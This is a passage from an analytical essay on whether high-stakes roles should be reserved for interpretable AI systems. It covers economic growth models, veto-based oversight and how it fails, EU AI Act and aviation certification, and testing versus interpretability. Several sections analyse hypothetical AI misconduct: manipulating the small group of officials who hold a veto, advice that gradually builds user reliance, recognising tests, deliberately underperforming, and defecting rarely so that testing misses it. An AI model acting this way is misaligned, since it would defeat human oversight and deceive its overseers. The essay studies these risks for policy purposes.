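A high cost does not necessarily slow growth. Suppose legible systems are always three years behind opaque ones but improve just as fast, and each group's resources depend only on how good its systems are. At 30% growth a year, the legible group would hold a steady share of about 31% of the total. The large multipliers for sparse networks would keep shrinking a group's share only if they also slowed its growth, for instance by leaving it less to reinvest.

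The two groups also don't match the proposal very well, because it would have almost everybody using opaque systems for most things. A country that reserved a few roles for legible systems might grow nearly as fast as one that reserved none. The example better describes a country or company that used legible systems widely while its rivals didn't.

### When copying fails

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, objected in the comments that an AI which defers to its user will also defer to the user's mistakes. If the user fails to understand a subtle strategy, for example, the AI can't copy it. Christiano replied that he did not mean an AI that waits for narrow instructions. The user might ask it to make money and keep the user in control of the company and its profits, and the AI would know as much as its unaligned rivals about which resources were worth having.

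The discussion then distinguished understanding a plan from evaluating it. With help from other AI systems, people might follow a procedure to score a plan that nobody fully understands. The distinction matters because a legible system could copy such a plan if it only had to produce output people can check and a reliable check existed. It could not copy the plan if it were limited to reasoning people can follow. Mathematics has proof checkers, but business strategy and diplomacy have no equivalent.

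Copying a rival's strategy can also fail between equals. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* gives Wei Dai's example of a game in which two players, A and B, take turns with a button. A player who presses it has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of making both lose. A player can also pass or surrender, and if both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning. Each player gets 3 points for winning and none if both lose. The players differ only in that A values a win by B at 2 points, while B gets nothing from a win by A.

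If A passes, B will press the button, because pressing gives B a 60% chance of 3 points, worth 1.8, while passing is worth only 1.5. Passing therefore gives A a 60% chance of 2 points, worth 1.2. Pressing first is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders at once, even though A moves first and has the same button.

A loses because it cares more than B about avoiding a disaster for both. People who choose legible systems because they fear a catastrophe are probably in A's position when they face a rival who fears it less, even if their systems are as capable as the rival's.

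### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI seizing it. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and deciding what to buy, and partly because none of the three can run without them. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does the work more cheaply, this second kind of influence shrinks, and the first may then shrink too. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want.

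When people lose control in one area, they can lose it in others too. Companies that no longer depend on human workers can spend their profits on lobbying, and AI-generated news and entertainment can change what voters ask for. This could happen without any AI system plotting it, and even if every reserved role remained legible. For example, a legible grid controller would keep the frequency at 50 hertz whether the electricity went to homes or to data centres.

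Opaque systems could start to gain control while people still appear to be doing the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that workers will probably compete with people assisted by AI before they compete with AI alone. If the assisted workers outperform everyone else but their work doesn't reflect human values very well, that work could spread through the economy while still being credited to people.

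Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence compared with AI but may still live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer protect even their basic interests. In the growth example, the legible group's disempowerment is only relative. It could become absolute if the richer group wanted the land, energy or water that the legible group lives on and no law stopped it.

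In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues underestimate how much people would resist losing control to AI. He says they describe only feedback loops that make matters worse, whereas real societies also react against changes they dislike. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and film and television writers have gone on strike for rules on AI. The workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Countries also have different laws and institutions, so he considers a uniform worldwide loss of human control unlikely.

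This is a good objection to treating the slide as inevitable, but it is less reassuring about how the slide would end. Jedlička himself notes that the loom-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He also expects people whose jobs depend on AI companies to defend those companies. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. Resistance is therefore likely to be most effective early, while employers still need human workers.

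### The veto reply

Defenders of the proposal can answer that control does not require wealth. A constitutional court receives a tiny part of the state's budget but can strike down its laws. An auditor can refuse to sign a company's accounts without owning any of its shares. In the same way, legible systems might hold a veto over dangerous actions even if opaque systems produced nearly everything.

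The overseers could also benefit from the growth of the systems they oversee. If a regulator charged opaque systems a fee of 1% of their output, its budget would grow as fast as that output. In the growth example, an annual levy of about 3.8% on the opaque group's resources, paid to the legible group, would keep the two groups' shares equal, and both would grow 25% a year.

The handicap may also be temporary, for example if legible systems did the alignment research that made capable general systems safe. If both groups grew at 30% after the first five years, the legible group would keep about 40% of the total indefinitely.

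These replies are better than they may seem, because the growth example leaves out law, and most powerful institutions depend on law for their power. But the fee and the levy both need someone able to collect them. A veto works only if it covers every dangerous action, the overseer keeps up, and the decision is enforced against parties who would rather ignore it. If each of these three conditions held 95% of the time, independently, about one dangerous action in seven would still get through.

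A veto works best on clearly dangerous actions that happen at a definite moment, such as ordering the ingredients of a nerve agent. It works badly on harm that builds up from steps that are each harmless. No overseer would block a firm from replacing one accountant with software, and as thousands of firms do the same, there is no obvious point at which the overseer should start refusing.

Advice is especially hard to cover, because the action that follows is a person's own. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can do nothing but talk. The user follows its advice some fraction of the time, and each message can change that fraction:

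new reliance = (1 − *δ*) × old reliance + *η* × (1 − old reliance)

Here *η* is how strongly the message encourages reliance, and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades. If *η* is 1% and nothing fades, a user who starts out ignoring the advice will follow it half the time after 69 messages. Safety checks would find no reliance before launch and nothing wrong with any single message.

Whether the AI builds up reliance depends on how long the relationship lasts. In Oberman's numerical example, a message that encourages reliance slightly lowers the user's approval of the AI now but raises it in every later round. The total gain exceeds the initial loss if the AI's memory is wiped after 16 rounds, but not if it is wiped after 15. A limit on reliance that the conversation cannot change would also help, though neither the limit nor the memory wipe would undo the effects of advice that people had already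 followed.

This model is deliberately simple and leaves out the many people who use advice to form a better plan of their own. It is still useful for assessing the veto reply, because it shows that an overseer who looks only for dangerous actions could approve every step while control passed to the adviser.

The earlier games between overseers and more capable systems suggest low success rates for oversight when the capability gap is large. Overseers may also be unable to keep up with the volume of activity. If the activity that needs checking grows 30% a year and a legible overseer's capacity grows 20%, an overseer that could check everything at the start will be able to check 45% of it after ten years and 9% after thirty. A fee on the activity could usually pay for more copies of a program that checks permissions, but there may not be enough people to hire who understand what they are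 approving.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which reviewers who face too many requests start to trust the machine and approve things by reflex. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that long use of AI erodes the skills that oversight requires. They want developers to give the needs of human overseers as much weight as the abilities of agents. A legible system could help by producing work that reviewers can follow, but reviewers would still need time and practice to follow it.

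A court's ruling takes effect because officials enforce it. In the growth example, the opaque group has 92% of all resources after 30 years and would presumably pay most of the taxes. A government that depended on those taxes would hesitate to enforce a veto against the group. Companies might also threaten to move to a country without the veto, so the differences between countries that Jedlička finds reassuring could weaken enforcement.

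The people who hold the veto are another weak point because there are so few of them. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an AI whose goal really is everyone's welfare. Killing people would defeat that goal, but manipulating the few officials who can overrule the AI might not. If 8,000 people hold the veto in a world of 8 billion, they are a millionth of the population. Under Clark's assumptions, the harm of manipulating them would deter the AI only if escaping their veto added no more than a millionth of everything it could achieve.

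The calculation depends on the strong assumptions that the AI adds up welfare person by person, treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. An AI that was unsure of its goal would have a reason to want overseers, and one that valued self-government for everybody would count manipulating the officials as a loss to all 8 billion people. Manipulation might also require too much effort or risk to be worthwhile. Still, the calculation shows why good intentions towards the public may not protect a small group of overseers.

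Officials who rarely use a veto may still have the power to use it. Clark distinguishes trust, in which well-informed overseers step in less often because the AI has behaved well, from capture, in which the AI has limited what they know or can do. The two look alike from outside. Legible reasoning would be most valuable here, because overseers who could follow it would have better grounds for telling trust from capture. They would lose that advantage if they relied on an opaque assistant for explanations, and Oberman notes that the people who run institutions use AI too.

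### If every opaque system were aligned

Some of these worries would disappear if every opaque system did what its owner intended. No system would sabotage its successor or look for mistakes in a guardrail. The contest Christiano describes between people and unaligned AI would end, though people could still use their systems to compete with each other.

The growth example would work as before, except that influence would pass to the people who own the opaque systems. Humanity would have lost little if nearly everyone owned a share, but if a few hundred people owned nearly all of the systems, everyone else could be as powerless as if the systems had taken over for themselves. Gwern's trading firm would still want to remove its human overseer, and reviewers would still lose skills they no longer practised. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* argues more generally that people could lose power,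 or even die out, even if developers prevented AI systems from seeking power.

Two cases are harder to classify. Oberman's adviser encourages reliance because its training rewards approval. A developer who wanted it to help people would call that misaligned, while one who wanted people to keep using the product might be satisfied. Clark's benevolent AI has the goal its designers wrote down, but they didn't specify that people should remain able to overrule it, which they would have wanted.

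A legible overseer is best suited to dangers from misaligned systems, because these often involve an action it could block. Gradual disempowerment may involve no such action. The remedies for it are more political, such as taxing AI profits and requiring human oversight of important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues regard even these as stopgaps. Stopgaps could be enough if legible systems' handicap is temporary, but a country that meant to rely on such systems permanently would need lasting remedies.

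## What could keep opaque systems out of the reserved roles?

If operators choose freely, many will replace a legible system once an opaque one is cheaper or does the job better. Legal duties, certification, liability and insurance, public procurement, or buyers' preference for systems they can check could each change that choice.

A law that bars opaque systems from a role changes the competition most, because a legible system then only has to outperform human staff, older software and other legible systems. Every operator under the law bears the extra cost, so none loses business to a domestic rival that avoids it. Compulsory certification has the same effect if only legible systems can get the certificate. A voluntary certificate is much weaker, because it helps only buyers who would pay for a safer product but cannot judge themselves whether a product is safer.

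Liability lets opaque systems compete but makes their failures more expensive for operators. Suppose an opaque controller has one chance in 1,000 each year of causing $500 million of damage, and a legible one has one chance in 5,000. To cover expected losses, an insurer would have to charge at least $500,000 a year for the opaque controller and $100,000 for the legible one. The operator would save money with the legible controller if it added less than $400,000 a year to other costs. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns. If the operator has only $50 million and no insurance, the legible controller reduces its own expected losses by only $40,000 a year, and most of the reason to choose it disappears. Liability is therefore weakest for the largest disasters, unless the law also requires operators to insure against them and insurers are willing to sell the coverage.

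An insurer would also need evidence that the legible system is safer. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) suggests that insurers could examine the circuits that matter for safety, and that certifiers could repeat standard tests on those circuits for each new version. The paper has no data on premiums, and it acknowledges that the methods do not yet scale to the leading models.

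Opacity may become a disadvantage in European courts. A revised EU directive on product liability covers software sold after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively hard to prove, a court can presume the defect exists once the claimant shows that it is likely. A developer who can show how its system reached a decision can more easily rebut that presumption.

Public procurement can spare each hospital from paying the whole extra cost of its own legible system. A government that buys such systems spreads the cost over all taxpayers and gives developers a first customer. Buyers' own demand for legible systems needs no government action, but it could end after a few years without a serious accident.

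### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates many of the reserved roles. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it has a listed sensitive use, such as critical infrastructure or credit scoring, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records and test for accuracy. They must also enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it.

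None of these duties applies yet. The duties for the listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The Act comes closest to requiring legibility in its transparency rule. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, developers must design a high-risk system so that the organisations using it can "interpret a system’s output and use it appropriately". They must also supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and known risks. Developers must provide information that helps explain the output only "where applicable".

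This duty concerns design, but a developer can fulfil it without making the system's world model or reasoning legible. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, recommends explainability techniques for compliance, and developers can apply many of these to a finished black box. Lenders responded similarly to the US requirement to give reasons for refusing credit. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them, but excludes decisions by critical infrastructure systems.

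Legible and opaque systems can both qualify. Under the 2026 amendments, the kinds of AI that outside assessors may specialise in include generative AI, AI agents and expert systems, which follow rules people wrote. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems such as face recognition currently involve outside assessors, so a company that sells a safety controller to a power grid will assess its own product.

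The amendments may even favour older opaque systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the developer can keep selling new copies. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An opaque controller launched in 2027 could therefore compete for years against a legible one launched in 2028 that must meet every requirement. The exemption is less useful to a developer that keeps improving its model, since a significant design change would end the exemption.

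The Act probably gives legible systems a small advantage, because their developers should find it easier to document risks and support human oversight. That advantage is unlikely to decide many purchases when there is a tenfold difference in cost.

### Aircraft software

Aviation has come much closer to requiring legibility. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, ranks software by how much harm its failure could cause. It sets no objectives for software whose failure would not affect safety, and 71 for software whose failure could cause a crash. Developers of the most critical software have to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and all the code back to a requirement, so an assessor can ask why any line is there.

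The developers also have to test the logic of every decision in the code. Suppose the panels that slow an aircraft after landing may open only if the pilot has armed them and either the wheels are spinning or the landing gear is compressed. They must show that each of these three conditions can change the outcome by itself, which takes at least four tests.

Neither check works well on a neural network. Most of its code is a short routine that multiplies and adds, so a single test can run nearly all of it. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and no individual weight corresponds to a requirement.

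Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has responded with guidance rather than a ban on neural networks. The guidance is built partly on "learning assurance", which means checking the training data, the training process and how the finished network performs in the conditions it is meant for. Developers must also provide explanations suited to the people who use the system. If a network's inner workings can't be understood well enough, developers must reduce the remaining risk by other means. So far the guidance covers systems that assist people and, at the next level, systems that EASA describes as making decisions automatically under human oversight.

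The EU's 2026 amendments leave this arrangement in place. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, aviation keeps its own certification authorities, and the European Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

Aviation therefore supports both sides. An expensive requirement to make software traceable has lasted for decades, because no airliner can carry passengers without a certificate and every manufacturer has to meet similar standards. But the industry is now cautiously preparing to allow components that nobody can trace this way, and a regulator with less experience might move faster.

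Traceable software can also be dangerous. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The software met its specification, but it relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing had underestimated how serious a malfunction would be. A rule reserving roles for legible systems would depend on the same kind of judgement, because somebody would have to decide in advance which failures could be catastrophic.

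### Two routes to a law

Riggs Smith describes two ways in which a safer product could lead to regulation, each with an American precedent.

One possibility is that a voluntary standard becomes law. The American College of Radiology began accrediting mammography clinics in 1987. According to Riggs Smith, only half of the clinics applied and only half of those passed, and Congress made accreditation compulsory in 1992. He adds that the first company with a properly interpretable product would have a commercial reason to lobby for a similar law.

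In the other, a disaster speeds up a rule that is already feasible. In 1982, seven people died after somebody put cyanide in capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued rules on tamper-resistant packaging within two months.

The dates are right, but the details make both precedents less encouraging. Clinics did not need a certificate until October 1994, seven years after the voluntary scheme began. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, had also helped by paying for screening from 1991 and setting its own quality conditions. The packaging rule took only about five weeks, partly because manufacturers wanted it. Their customers were frightened, and local governments had begun to write separate rules. Even with the new seals, another woman died from poisoned Tylenol capsules in 1986.

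The analogy is weakest on cost. A seal added a few cents to a bottle, and a clinic could pass accreditation by buying better equipment and training that were already available. Sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones, and nobody can yet sell a fully legible version of a capable general model. A legislature that demanded one after a disaster would in effect ban AI from the role. That might be the right decision, but it would meet far more resistance than a rule requiring seals on bottles.

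Neither rule required anyone to accept worse results. Accredited clinics took clearer pictures, whereas a legible diagnostic system might miss cancers that an opaque one would find. Inspectors also had simple tests, such as X-raying a plastic block containing imitation tumours and counting how many showed up, but there is no agreed test for whether people understand a neural network.

A rule requiring readable reasoning would fit the packaging precedent much better. Companies already sell models that write out their reasoning, which probably costs far less than using a sparse network. After a serious accident, a government could quickly require any model that works on infrastructure or oversees other AI systems to reason in readable text. It would also have to stop developers from penalising what models write in that reasoning. This would secure only one kind of legibility. It is feasible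 now, but may not be if every leading developer abandons readable reasoning before the accident.

### How the boundary leaks

Even a strict rule protects only the roles it covers, and an opaque system can influence a role without formally holding it. The European Commission's draft guidance on critical infrastructure shows how easily this could happen. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared in May. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples of which systems would count as high-risk:

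| AI system | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights in response to traffic | Yes |
| Measures pressure in a drinking-water system | Yes |
| Warns a grid control centre of a coming outage | No, because the operator decides what to do |
| Forecasts imbalances on the grid | No, although errors could affect the grid's stability |
| Watches a grid's networks for cyberattacks | No, because it is used solely for cybersecurity |

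The systems that warn and forecast are advisers. If operators start following an opaque forecast nearly every time, it will influence the grid almost as much as a controller would, without being subject to any of the duties for high-risk systems. A better rule might classify a system by how often people depart from its advice. A system that operators follow 99 times in 100 could count as a controller, even if a person carries out each action.

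*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls these criteria a "narrow gateway". A system falls within the infrastructure category only if a government has designated its user as a "critical entity", so the same software may be high-risk at one water company and not at another. A company that doesn't want to reveal its designation can write the high-risk requirements into its purchasing documents instead. Any other buyer could presumably do the same, which would apply the requirements to systems the law doesn't cover.

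According to McCann FitzGerald, the draft treats supervising another system that performs a safety function as a safety function in itself, so an AI overseer of a grid's safety controls could be high-risk. The amended Act also covers any component whose failure would endanger health or safety, and a court might apply that test more broadly than the draft's examples do.

Emergency exemptions could also let opaque systems into the reserved roles. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 46 Derogation from Conformity Assessment Procedure* reproduces a rule that lets authorities approve a high-risk system before anyone has assessed it, for a limited period while the assessment goes ahead. The permitted reasons include protecting "key industrial and infrastructural assets", so the exemption applies to some of the roles that the proposal would reserve. Temporary approval is sensible when only the paperwork is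 missing, but under a rule that required legibility, an opaque system could not become legible in that time. The authority would have to remove it just as operators had begun to rely on it, possibly before the emergency had ended. The Act also excludes national security entirely, as the text held by the Emerging Technology Observatory confirms, and a government could describe defending a power grid as national security.

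AI companies' own use of opaque systems is harder to regulate, because much of it involves no sale. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include alignment research or the oversight of coding agents inside a company, and the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. A rule about what customers may buy would not affect OpenAI's agents, which already carry out much of the company's research. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, required the largest developers to send state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but it did not reserve any job for a legible system.

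Other countries may not adopt the same boundary. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also covers foreign companies that sell into the EU market, but the EU cannot control what those companies sell elsewhere. How much that matters depends on the role. A French hospital or water company will not lose most of its customers because a foreign one uses a better opaque system. A bank might, and a laboratory doing alignment research could fall behind foreign laboratories that were making AI more capable. ARIA has lost hope of a timely international agreement on gatekeepers, which suggests that roles exposed to foreign competition will be hard to protect.

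Local, physical roles therefore seem the easiest to reserve, but they are often fixed-standard roles, where legible systems need the least protection. Legible systems need more protection in alignment research and cyber defence, where opaque systems can get around the restrictions in several ways.

### Is reliability enough?

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) think a boundary based on legibility is a mistake. In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, they accept that studying a system's internal workings can reveal faults that tests miss, but they don't think such study should decide whether anyone may use the system. Nobody understands how a surgeon's brain reaches each decision, and societies let surgeons operate because of exams, supervised practice, monitoring of results, malpractice claims and the power to take away a licence.

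They would authorise a particular use of AI instead of a model in general. One reason is that ability varies sharply between similar tasks. In an experiment they cite, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to get one complex task right. Each use would have to meet six conditions:

- It stays within a defined area.
- Somebody independent can check the outputs.
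- The operator monitors performance after release.
- A named party is responsible.
- People affected can appeal.
- There is a procedure for withdrawing the system.

Failing any one of these would block authorisation. This is a demanding standard. In a review of 692 FDA-approved AI medical devices, only 62 had documents that included a study to track performance after release.

Konrad and colleagues also argue that understanding a system does not guarantee control over it. In one clinical test, researchers could detect information about a hazard inside a model 53 percentage points more often than the model's answers reflected it. This is a good argument against relying on legibility to correct a model, but it is less persuasive against using legibility as an alarm. A hospital that could see hazard information inside the model but not in its answer could stop the model and call a doctor.

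The economists Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess reached a similar conclusion in *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021). They modelled a regulator who cannot fully understand a lender's algorithm and whose aims differ somewhat from the lender's. They found that requiring algorithms simple enough to be fully transparent loses too much accuracy if the difference in aims is limited and the best algorithm is complex. The regulator does better with an audit aimed at the specific way the lender might misbehave, such as treating racial groups differently. Their tests on consumer lending data supported this.

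These arguments seem right for many opaque systems. A network that reads scans or forecasts the weather has no information about whether it is being tested. If a scan-reading network makes no errors in 3,000 randomly chosen cases, a hospital can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar cases is below 0.1%.

The calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way in use as it did in the test, but a capable general model may not. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, had to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, it would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. They also cite experiments showing that models can deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities.

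Testing can catch a deceptive system that recognises most tests if it misbehaves whenever it fails to recognise one. A system like this that recognises 80% of tests has about a 1% chance of getting through 20 independent tests. But another system with the same recognition rate might misbehave in only one of every 10,000 cases that it takes to be real, perhaps when the stakes are highest. It would then misbehave in one test in 50,000, and 1,000 tests would have only a 2% chance of catching it. More testing helps little against such a system, and monitoring after release may detect the misbehaviour only once the harm is done.

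The comparison with surgeons also fails here. A surgeon who wanted to harm patients would usually have to do it one at a time, and the hospital could suspend her after the first suspicious death. Thousands of copies of an AI system could act at the same moment, and if they caused an irreversible disaster, it would be too late to withdraw the system's licence. Blattner and colleagues' result holds only if the difference in aims is limited, and a regulator could not assume that about a deceptive system.

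Konrad and colleagues concede that inspecting a system's internal workings is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, and that such evidence is necessary where nothing else is reliable. But they reject requiring it for every system, which seems reasonable because most systems are not capable of this kind of deception.

A sensible rule could therefore depend on the system as well as the job. A narrow network with a good record could work in a hospital or a power station under conditions like those Konrad and colleagues propose. A general model that can tell when it is being tested would also have to be legible enough for people to look for deception directly, above all if it oversees other systems or does alignment research. Today's methods cannot meet that requirement for the most capable models. Until they can, a regulator who applied the rule strictly would have to keep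 those models out of such roles.
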